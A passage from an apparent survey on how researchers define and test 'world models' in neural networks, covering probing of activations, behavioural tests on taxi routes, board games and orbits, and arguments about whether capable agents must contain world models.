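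If a model generates a video from the sentence "a car drives south from C to F" and every shadow is correct, World Labs would count the model as a renderer, its first kind of world model, but it warns that renderers are no basis for designing a building or training a robot. Zeng and colleagues would say it is not a world model, because it received only a sentence and never had to interpret its surroundings. They accept that generating video shows some understanding of physics, but consider this irrelevant.

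Tian and colleagues would reject it too, for a different reason. Their definition has three parts. The system infers a state z from its history, predicts how z changes after an intervention c, and generates an observation from the result:

z_t ~ q(z_t | history), z_{t+1} ~ p(z_{t+1} | z_t, c_t), observation ~ g(· | z_{t+1})

When a real observation arrives, the system has to revise z before predicting further. If a user places a barrier between C and F, drives off and comes back, the barrier is still there in a generative world model, because the intervention changed z and later frames depend on z. An ordinary text-to-video model has no c that could arrive partway through the clip and no z that outlasts it, so if asked for the same town again, it starts from scratch.

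Chu and colleagues are less restrictive. Their first level allows prediction without actions. Their second requires a system to respond sensibly when someone changes an action or a premise, and a prompt is a premise. A tester could change "south from C" to "west from C" and see whether the car now arrives at B. A text-to-video model could meet the conditions of level 2, at least for short clips, if the change has the right effect, the clip stays coherent and the motion obeys physics. Experiments like those of Kang and colleagues and Motamed and colleagues would then determine whether a model qualifies. They wouldn't settle the question under Zeng and colleagues' definition, because a text-to-video model lacks perception even if its physics is perfect.

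The Shanghai team thinks that sorting systems by output overlooks what matters most, the internal model. The same model could be decoded into pixels, object positions or proposed actions, so its outputs don't define it. World Labs partly agrees, since it describes its three categories as projections of a single underlying understanding. But the team's own definition is hard to apply without examining a system's internals. It requires a compressed account of how the physical world changes, and a system that had only memorized cases could produce many of the same clips.

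The proposals also disagree about planners, which World Labs counts as a kind of world model, while Chu and colleagues treat choosing actions as a separate task. Chu and colleagues include models of websites and software, which Zeng and colleagues exclude because they have little to do with the physical world. World Labs puts Genie 3 among the renderers, alongside text-to-video, because it outputs images, whereas Odyssey's *On the Origin of Species (of World Models)* classes Genie and the company's own systems as models that predict how the world changes after an action. Tian and colleagues say that interactive models in general complete the cycle of action, observation and correction over short periods.

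Some of these distinctions suit the companies that make them. World Labs calls simulators the most consequential of its three categories and sells Marble as its first step towards one. Odyssey's classification puts its products in the tradition of Ha and Schmidhuber. That doesn't make either classification wrong, but it is a reason to examine what a definition lets someone do with a system.

The stricter definitions are more useful for choosing actions, because predicting what traffic usually does is not enough to compare the results of two possible turns. Prompting the system with each turn helps if words can specify the action precisely enough, which is doubtful for the joint movements of a robot arm.

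Still, a video generator may already have learned a lot that helps it predict the results of actions, so a flat "no" is too simple. World Labs points to recent robotics work that trains an existing video generator to predict actions and their results together. The adapted version of Cosmos that Meta's researchers tested was a generator of this sort. It predicted the results of actions, which is enough to make it a predictive model, even though planning with it was slow and failed at pick-and-place.

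## A world model as an internal state that can be read and changed

A system's videos can't show for certain what it has stored internally, so interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, look at the activations. Under Li and colleagues' definition, a network has a world model if a simple function can read the state of the world, or a simplified version of it, from the activations. Such an *internal state model* doesn't have to predict anything, and good predictions don't prove that a network has one. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no point in calling that list a model of the game.

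### Two routes to the same answer

The definition begins with the world, W, which for the driving program is the town with all its cars and weather. The network receives only an input X, which the observation function α produces from W. Here α consists of people driving and writing down their trips, and X is a line of text such as "A to F: east east". The network's first stage, f₁, turns the input into activations Z, and its second stage, f₂, turns the activations into an output Y, here a probability for each possible next word.

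M is a much simpler version of the world, in this case the column and row of the junction where the car is. There are two routes from W to M. A person in the street can look at the car and note its column and row, which is a function φ from W to M. The other route follows the data: the trip becomes text, the network turns the text into activations, and a probe g reads a column and row from them. Z contains a world model if both routes give the same answer:

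φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The right-hand side means applying α first, then f₁, then g. If the observer sees the car at C, the probe must output "third column, northern row", and it must be right at the other junctions too. A probe always produces some numbers, and only this agreement links them to the car. Real networks make errors, so researchers look for approximate agreement, which allows for a network that uses a world model for some of its answers and heuristics for the rest.

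Both φ and g must be simple. If g could be any function, a researcher could choose one at random, call its output M, and define φ as whatever makes the routes agree. Every network would then have a world model. A complicated probe might also compute the car's position itself from traces of the text in the activations. Li and colleagues therefore choose g from a class fixed in advance, usually linear functions, and require φ to be something a person can describe or carry out.

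### Further conditions

A network can satisfy the equation for uninteresting reasons, for example because M was already readable from the input. The world model is *learned* only if no comparably simple function reads M directly from X. The driving program fails this test because the car's column is just the column of the starting junction, plus one for each "east" and minus one for each "west". The words "north" and "south" give the row in the same way. A probe that finds the position in the activations therefore doesn't show that the network computed it.

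The result would mean more if the records said "left", "right" and "straight on". A car driving clockwise around the town moves one column east by going straight on at B, but one column west by going straight on at E. No fixed weight for "straight on" gives the right column, so the network would have to combine the words in a less obvious way.

M may also be part of the answer. If engineers trained the program to print the name of the junction after each move, its activations would have to contain the position. A world model is *emergent* if no simple function reads M from the output. The ordinary driving program passes, because on a trip to F the correct next word is "east" at both A and B, so the output doesn't reveal where the car is. (Other researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a different idea.)

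The *causal* condition excludes information that is present but unused. Changing M in the activations must change the output in the way the new value of M predicts, as when a change from C to E turns "south" into "east". In the strongest version, M determines the whole output. Position alone can't do that, because the right move also depends on the destination. Li and colleagues expect to find such complete models only in artificial tasks, and otherwise accept an M that predicts one aspect of the output:

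h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

On the left, the network produces its output and h measures the chosen aspect. On the right, φ₂ predicts that aspect from M alone. The aspect has to vary, because φ₂ could predict a constant without using M.

Finally, a world model is *local* if it holds only in some contexts. This relaxes the definition, and Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems. Their example is an experiment by Jacob Andreas's group at MIT, which Andreas describes in the lecture *Language Models as World Models* (2024). The group gave language models instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers, and a linear probe recovered the exact contents of about 75% of the beakers. But assuming that nothing ever changes gives the right contents for 63%, and later work traced much of the probe's success to whether the text had said to empty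 a beaker. Even if the world model is real, there is no evidence that it explains anything when the text is about something else.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next character. One of its 4,096 units turned out to track whether the review was favourable. A simple cut-off on this unit classified 92.3% of film reviews correctly, and using all the units raised that only to 92.9%. Here is how the unit fits the definition, next to the driving program:

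| Symbol | Driving program | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| W | The town and its traffic | Reviewers and their feelings |
| α | Driving trips and recording them | Writing and collecting reviews |
| X | The trip record so far | The review so far |
| Y | Probabilities for the next word | Probabilities for the next character |
| M | The car's column and row | The writer's sentiment |
| φ | An observer in the street | A person labelling the review |
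| g | A linear probe | The value of one unit |

Whether this model counts as learned depends on the comparison. Since g reads a single unit, the matching function of the input would read a single character, which carries almost no information about sentiment, so the unit passes easily. A classifier that used words and runs of up to three words is a harder test. It scored 91.87%, so counting phrases works nearly as well as reading the unit. But that classifier learned from reviews that people had labelled, while the network developed its unit without labels.

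The model is emergent, because the network was trained only to predict characters. It is also causal, though incomplete. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at 1, the network wrote favourable reviews, and at −1 it wrote unfavourable ones, although some of these contained favourable sentences. The unit can't determine the whole output, because knowing that a reviewer is unhappy isn't enough to predict the next letter.

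What the network learned also seems limited to the kind of text it was trained on, product reviews. On reviews of businesses, its activations gave good results after about ten labelled examples, but thousands more improved the results little. The researchers suggest that product reviews had taught it nothing about things like hospitality and atmosphere. The network also did poorly on a test built from descriptions of images.

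### Places and dates in language models

A harder question is whether a language model has a map of the actual world. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the activations at the end of each name. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The largest model scored 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for the year in which a historical figure died, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. More complicated probes did hardly any better.

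The agreement between the two routes is therefore good, and the world model is emergent, because nobody trained Llama-2 to output coordinates. The causal evidence is more limited. In the smallest model, Gurnee and Tegmark found a unit that tracks release dates. When they prompted the model with text saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19", changing this unit's value changed the decade the model predicted. For places, they set single units to zero and found that the model got worse at certain predictions, such as that Mount Etna is in Europe. This shows that the units affect the model's predictions, but not that moving a city on the internal map would change the model's answers about that city accordingly.

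Gurnee and Tegmark also raised a serious objection to their own finding. The network might record only which country a place is in, and the probe could then learn where each country belongs on the map. To check, they trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. On an error scale where chance is 0.5, the largest model's error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. They call this weak evidence that the network represents location itself.

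#### What word associations already contain

Li and colleagues doubt that this world model is learned, because the way words occur together already contains a rough map. For example, texts about Egyptian towns mention the Nile, and texts about Norwegian towns mention fjords. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the objection on Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of places and people. He replaced the network's activations with static vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise which words a word tends to appear with. Some vectors stood for individual words and others for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places or people with the same name.

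| What the probe reads | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Word vectors (Wikipedia) | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
| Article vectors (Wikipedia) | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The high scores are also weaker evidence of an internal map than they seem. Knowing only each place's country, and guessing the average position of that country's places, would score about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every type of vector and both language models did worse on that continent than always guessing the average would have.

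Llama-2's activations encode more about a place's location than which country it is in. After Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that linearly identified the country, a new probe still ordered places within countries with a correlation of about 0.55. Also removing what the word vectors could explain reduced the correlation to 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude. Llama-2 also had to identify each place from its name alone, whereas the article vectors already specified which place was meant.

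Whether the map counts as learned depends on what one treats as the input, X. If X is the name as a string of letters, the map is learned, because the letters of "Cairo" don't indicate where Cairo is. But a network first converts each piece of a name into a list of numbers that it adjusted during training. For Llama-2, the average of these lists already gives an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both after further processing. If X is these lists, the network still adds a good deal, though much of what it adds is better sorting by country.

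*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) helps explain where the map comes from. It proves that, in simple word-vector models, regularities in how words occur together produce curved sheets for geography and lines for historical time, which linear probes can easily read. The predictions also hold for a range of larger networks. A map that comes from word associations can still be accurate and useful, but finding one doesn't show that a network has learned anything beyond those associations.

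Barenholtz examines two studies from 2026 that make similar claims about internal states. One found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations predict what a character in a story feels, and the other found that the activations of 25 open models separate descriptions of pain from other sentences. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, his static vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88 on the pain sentences, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. They scored 0.84 to 0.88 on similar emotion stories. Both studies also reported that changing the activations changed the models' behaviour. This is stronger evidence, which static vectors can't explain away, and it supports the causal condition.

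### How far to trust a probe

A probe can succeed because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how to detect this in probes that read each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from a network's activations. They trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary has a random label. Grammar can't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

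A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have done nearly as well with meaningless labels. The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion about where information is. The first layer of the network being probed gave slightly higher accuracy than the second but lower selectivity.

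*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning can correct an answer when researchers copy them into another run. Earlier states do so more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising how early a state is. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

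Control tasks assume that the activations contain nothing that helps with random labels, but activations usually reveal which word the network is reading, and that is all a probe needs to look up a memorised label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74% on the control and so looked unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite. As an alternative to control tasks, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly the labels can be described with the help of the activations, which accounts for the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy.

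Selectivity doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe reads. Many researchers test this by deleting the activation direction the probe relies on and checking whether the network performs worse. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that the deletion often doesn't remove the information. Suppose the driving program stores the car's position twice and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second. If the network also reads the second copy, its output stays correct, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it never used the position.

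In every case Jiang checked, a new probe recovered the original accuracy. He then kept deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance. In two pretrained networks, this reduced task accuracy by 71% and 89%, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. The networks had depended on information that had seemed irrelevant in the simpler test. The experiments used fairly small networks, and his method can miss information stored nonlinearly.

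### Maps and simulators

None of these conditions involves actions. Li and colleagues left them out to keep the definition minimal, and hope that later work will add them. An internal state model can therefore represent that the car is at C without representing what would happen if it turned south. A predictive model also need not contain an internal state model. Li and colleagues note that the networks of Ha and Schmidhuber don't necessarily satisfy the definition, because good predictions of the next frame don't guarantee that a simple function can read the state from the activations.

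Andreas treats this as a difference of degree between kinds of model, using the solar system as his example. A map shows which planet is farthest from the sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with planets on arms, also shows when the planets will next line up, but its gears fix the orbits, so it can't show what would happen if Mars and the Earth changed places. A simulator can, because it calculates the planets' motion from the forces on them. Each successive kind of model can be used to answer more questions but takes more work to build and run. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, classes Gurnee and Tegmark's result as a map, and Gurnee and Tegmark describe it as an ingredient of a world model, not a "dynamic causal world model".

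In 2024 Andreas placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries when they are only producing text, and closer to simulators when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps. Current models routinely do both. But a program the model runs, or a calculation it writes down, is outside its activations at any one moment, so a probe that reads those activations may miss most of the simulation.

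In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) require a world model to be more than a map. It has to preserve the causal structure of real things, such as objects that have shapes and respond to forces. They also warn against generalising from small networks trained on board games such as Othello. Those networks train on over a million games from a relatively small domain, whose building blocks (the squares and what can be on each one) are easy to list. It is unclear whether even the largest collections of text cover the physical world as densely, and much of that world may not break down into such a list.

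Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, keep to states but demand all of them. In their account, hidden variables z produce the data through an unknown function, x = ψ(z). A network has learned the world model if its internal representation Φ recovers those variables, apart from some simple transformation T:

Φ(x) = T(z)

The sentiment neuron would fail under this account because it recovers only one of the many things that shape a review. The account is less strict in other respects. It has no causal condition, so a network could pass without using the variables it recovers.

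Zhang and colleagues also ask when a network would learn such a model. The data alone can't ensure it, because infinitely many scrambled versions of z fit equally well. They assume that networks tend towards simple solutions, and measure complexity by how many inputs a calculation has to combine at once. For a single task, they prove that going directly from data to answer is never more complex than recovering z first. With many tasks, a network can recover z once and reuse it, which is simpler overall if reuse removes enough complexity across the tasks. They prove, under further assumptions about the tasks, that the simplest solution then recovers the true variables. The driving program could learn the first move for all 30 trips without a map, but a program that also had to estimate journey times and identify neighbouring junctions would be more likely to learn a map.

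## A world model as structure shown in behaviour

Researchers can also test the driving program without examining its activations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) look only at which sequences a system accepts. They count a system as having a world model if it treats two situations as the same exactly when the real states are the same.

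In the six-junction town, a car that goes east from A and a car that goes west from C both arrive at B. The streets ahead are the same for both, so the program should accept the same further moves after either route. A car that goes east from D arrives at E, and the program should accept some sequence of further moves for it that it rejects for the cars at B. A world model in this sense is *recovered structure*, which a program can have whatever its activations look like.

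The definition applies to any world that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite number of states, and each action in a state either leads to one particular next state or is illegal. Street maps and board games fit this description.

### Why legal next moves are a weak test

Earlier studies often checked whether a network's next move was legal. In principle that is enough, since Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the whole automaton if, after every possible sequence, it gives some probability to each legal next move and none to any other. But a network that nearly meets this condition has not necessarily recovered nearly all of the automaton's structure.

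Their example is a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is illegal only if the column is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board. But on a board 1,000 rows high, its next move is legal in more than 99% of states, because few states have a full column.

The town has the same problem on a small scale. B and E have the same exits, so a program that confuses them still gives a legal next move, and the error shows up one move later. "East, south" is legal from B, where it leads through C to F. It is illegal from E, because east leads to F and no street leads south from there.

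In the late 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that in the smallest automaton for a given set of legal sequences, any two different states differ in at least one legal continuation. The theorem doesn't limit the length of that continuation. Vafa and colleagues show two Connect-4 boards on which exactly the same sequences shorter than four moves are legal. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are also legal on both.

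### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues turned the theorem into two tests. A network gives every move at least a tiny probability, so they count a sequence as accepted if each of its moves has a probability above 1%.

The *compression* test uses two routes that lead to the same state. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the network after one route, then check whether the network also accepts them after the other. If it rejects any of them, the pair fails. The score is the average over many states.

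The *distinction* test takes routes to two different states, q₁ and q₂. Let T be the set of minimal sequences that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, where "minimal" means that no earlier part of the sequence already separates the two states. Let M be the corresponding set for the network, the minimal sequences it accepts after the route to q₁ but not after the route to q₂. Then

recall = share of T that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second

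precision = share of M that is really legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂

For B and E, the two-move sequences in T are "east, south" and "west, south". Suppose the program accepts "east, south" only after the route to B, but accepts "west, south" after both routes. Its recall is then 1/2. If it also accepts "east, east" only after the route to B, M contains "east, south" and "east, east". Since "east, east" is illegal from both junctions, precision is also 1/2.

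Both tests are necessary. The random Connect-4 program accepts every move on every board, so it never treats two routes to the same board differently. It therefore gets a perfect compression score, but its distinction recall is zero.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took pick-up and drop-off points from records of New York taxi rides in 2014 and computed the turns between them. The three training sets contained 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million "noisy" shortest paths (with street lengths varied to imitate traffic) and 91 million random walks. Each line of data gave the origin, the destination and a series of compass directions.

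They trained networks from scratch to predict the next direction, using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The best network for shortest paths had 89 million parameters, and the best ones for the other two sets had 1.5 billion each.

| Training routes | Legal next moves | Position probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
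| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first network found the true shortest path on 97% of trips it had not seen in training. All three networks do extremely well on the older tests, but the first two fail every new test. Even the network trained on random walks treats two routes to the same state differently half the time.

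The researchers also drew the map implied by each network's directions. Their algorithm used the real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a network's directions required it. The maps contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. As a check, the researchers added random errors to correct directions, matching the random-walk network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

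In a further test, the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with other legal ones, and the network had to continue the route from there. The map stayed the same, although Quanta Magazine describes the test as blocking streets. When 1% of turns were replaced at random, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. That network's training data had no examples of a car turning away from its destination. The random-walk network's training data had many, and its routes were still valid on 97% of trips with half the turns replaced and on 74% with three-quarters replaced.

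The random-walk network's scores depend heavily on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, its compression score drops to 0.16. With a cut-off of one in a million, compression rises to 0.99, but distinction recall falls to 0.11 because the network now accepts nearly everything. Vafa and colleagues conclude that all the networks do badly at every cut-off, which is fair for the two trained on shortest paths but less so for the random-walk network. At one in 10,000, it scores 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for distinction precision and 0.97 for recall, a much milder failure than in the headline result.

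### An accurate map used unreliably

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026) examined the activations of the random-walk network and found an accurate map. They averaged the activations over many visits to each intersection, then used the averages to identify the car's position on new trips. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

An intervention confirmed that the network uses this information. When the car was one move from its destination, the researchers changed the encoded position to another intersection, also one move away but in a different direction. The network then chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, which it never did without the change. The network also encoded the streets, though less completely. When the researchers set a position and supplied a move, the correct next intersection became the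 most strongly encoded one for 77% of the streets they tested.

They then examined the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including the 94 that failed, the activations at the end of both routes identified the correct shared intersection. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination, 98% of pairs passed with the destination one to four moves away and 17% passed with it more than 60 moves away.

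Beckmann and colleagues attribute this to how the network stores the map. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the activations, so their codes overlap. Late in a trip, if the destination is still far off, the code for the true position weakens and another intersection's code can dominate. The network then gives moves that are legal at that intersection rather than at the true position. Being far from the destination late in a trip was rare in training but common in the tests. The resulting errors are systematic, which may be why the reconstructed map looked so much worse than one with random errors.

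The random-walk network therefore has an internal state model but lacks recovered structure. The behavioural result matters to a passenger, because a program with a good map can still lose its place on a long trip, while the internal result helps an engineer by suggesting what to repair. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, but nearly a third of the pairs still failed.

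Their findings don't show that the networks trained on shortest paths have a world model. In those networks, only 13% and 17% of intersections met the 90% standard, though this is a stricter test than the average accuracy that Vafa and colleagues had reported for their probe. The networks did encode and use the direction of the destination, much as the heuristic for the six-junction town is to drive towards the destination's column.

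Longer training also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random walks six times, because performance had not settled after the single pass used in 2024. Ordinary training then gave a compression score of 0.65 and valid routes on 85% of trips when three-quarters of the turns were replaced. They also trained a network to predict its own next internal state from the current one and the next move. This raised the figures to 0.71 and 95%, and the errors in the network's reconstructed map were sparse and mostly local. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that another change to training improved compression but slightly reduced distinction precision.

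Complete recovery may be impossible for any network that learns from examples. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, cite theoretical results that the most one can hope for is a network that generates only valid sequences, though not every valid sequence. They tested this weaker requirement on networks trained on chess games by constructing legal games designed to provoke an illegal next move. Every network failed, although some training methods and choices of data helped a great deal.

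### Learning a new task from a few examples

A network might do well at the task it was trained on but not use the true state when it learns a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for this, called the *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way when its data allow many. The probe does not involve reading activations.

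For the driving program, a researcher would give each junction a random label, 0 or 1, and give each of 100 routes the label of the junction where it ends. The researcher would then *fine-tune* a copy of the program, or train it further, on these examples and see which labels it gives to new routes. They would repeat this with many other random labellings, starting from the original program each time. If none of the 100 examples ends at E, there is no right answer for E, but a program that generalises by junction will still give all routes ending there the same label.

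Two scores summarise the results. Here φ(x) is the state that input x leads to, and m_D(x) is the prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D:

respecting state = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

distinguishing state = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

They tested this on a walker who moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. Every network they trained predicted legal next moves 100% of the time, but the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, did best, with 0.78 and 0.92.

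All five types of network were more likely to mistakenly give two positions the same label when their legal moves matched, as they do for the three middle positions. The same happened in Othello. This is the same kind of mistake as confusing B with E, and it makes sense for networks trained only to predict the next move. But the networks may still encode the finer distinctions. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network also encodes intersections with the same legal moves in similar ways, yet still distinguishes nearly all of them.

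#### Planets and forces

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits had learned Newton's laws. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

In Newton's account, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The force between a planet and its sun follows directly from it:

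F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the size of this force. The path of a light planet reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, but they included two known forces from each test system. For a network using Newton's law, only the distance would then remain to be worked out.

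They next ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. On five samples of solar systems it returned five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. As a control, they gave the true states to a simple method that averages the two most similar known cases. The same search then recovered Newton's law all five times, so the examples contained enough information to find the law.

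The network does not necessarily apply the five formulas as laws. A search for a formula always returns one, and when the predictions are poor it may well return a different one for each sample. The poor predictions themselves are stronger evidence, because a simple method with the right state did well.

#### Which state counts as the true one

The test also assumes that Newton's state is the one to look for. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, show how much the result depends on that choice. They first found that the input was a problem because Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance without representing distance accurately.

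Liu and colleagues trained their own networks on plain coordinates, adding some noise so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. With two positions, a linear probe could read the force from the activations almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). With 100 positions, the probe read the force less accurately (about 0.9), but it could read the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse at 0.998. The 100-position network had learned Kepler's description of the orbits, and it predicted them more accurately than the two-position network, which had learned Newton's.

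Kepler's ellipses correctly describe these orbits, so a network that uses them has learned something about its world, though not something that extends to questions about force. As with MuZero's merged states, whether that matters depends on what people want the network for. Vafa and colleagues accept that their method needs someone to specify the world model in advance, so a low score is evidence only that the network lacks that particular model.

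Liu and colleagues' reply has its own limits. All of its planets orbited a sun of the same mass, so the networks didn't need to work out any masses. The reply also relied on linear probes, which don't show whether a network would use the force when learning a new task.

Another possible objection is that fine-tuning overwrites what a network had learned. Vafa and colleagues' checks count somewhat against this. In Othello, the transformer's scores changed little between 10 and 500 steps of fine-tuning, although more steps should overwrite more. Their networks also learned new facts about the board better than untrained ones did, so some useful information from earlier training had survived.

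### Language models

The taxi and orbit networks were small by current standards, and each learned a single kind of sequence. A large language model is trained on text about streets and gravity in many contexts, so it won't necessarily fail in the same ways.

Vafa and colleagues therefore also tested language models, on puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" leave the same two arrangements, with A in the middle, so a model should accept the same further statements after either one. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. The best compression score among the eight models was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, and no model's recall exceeded 0.57.

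These compression scores sound worse than they are. To pass, a model had to give matching verdicts on five further statements, which took ten judgements. If it made each judgement correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass only 37% of the time. A low score shows that a model is unreliable, but a model that understands the puzzle and makes occasional mistakes would also score low.

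Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the moves of real chess games and asked it to write out the resulting board. They then sampled four-move sequences that were legal on its board and checked them against the true one. About 60% were legal on both boards after games of five moves, but only 1.5% were after games of 50 moves, the longest tested. The next move alone was nearly always legal, so, as with Connect-4, checking only that move would have missed most of the errors. Harang and colleagues caution that the results depend heavily on how the question is worded and on whether the model reasons step by step.

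The newest models tested on orbits were o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Vafa and colleagues gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of those times, then asked for the missing values. Most predictions were poor, and again no search recovered Newton's law. Overwriting can't explain the result, because this test involved no fine-tuning. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so the models also had to infer what they were predicting.

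All these language models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Training a model on the test environment can also make a large difference. *From Word to World* (2025) describes a version of the language model Qwen2.5 that researchers fine-tuned to predict what happens next in text-based environments. Action sequences worked out using its predictions usually also succeeded in the real environment, with consistency ratios of 91% to 96% for household tasks, science experiments and text adventures. In a simulated online shop, where search results are hard to predict, the ratio was typically below 80%. A predictive model needs high consistency of this kind, but the test doesn't check whether the model treats two different histories alike when they lead to the same state.

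## The argument that any broadly capable agent must contain a world model

The taxi network trained on shortest paths gave good directions without a coherent map, so skill at one kind of task doesn't guarantee a world model, though skill at enough different tasks might. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an outsider who can question a broadly capable agent can calculate the transition function from the agent's choices. They use "world model" to mean a predictive model.

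### Brooks and the good regulator

Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to Rodney Brooks. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) described mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices and had no central model. Each robot ran independent processes in parallel, each connected directly to the world through sensing and action. A robot built this way finds out whether a door is open by looking at it, so it has no stored record that could go out of date.

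Brooks's target was narrower than the title *Intelligence without Representation* suggests. A later historical review of the same name quotes him describing the traditional assumption that a robot needs an objective model of the world that identifies individual things and tracks them over time. It also quotes his remark that people often criticised him for advocating no representation at all. Müller's *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2007) judged Brooks's approach promising for fully intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones.

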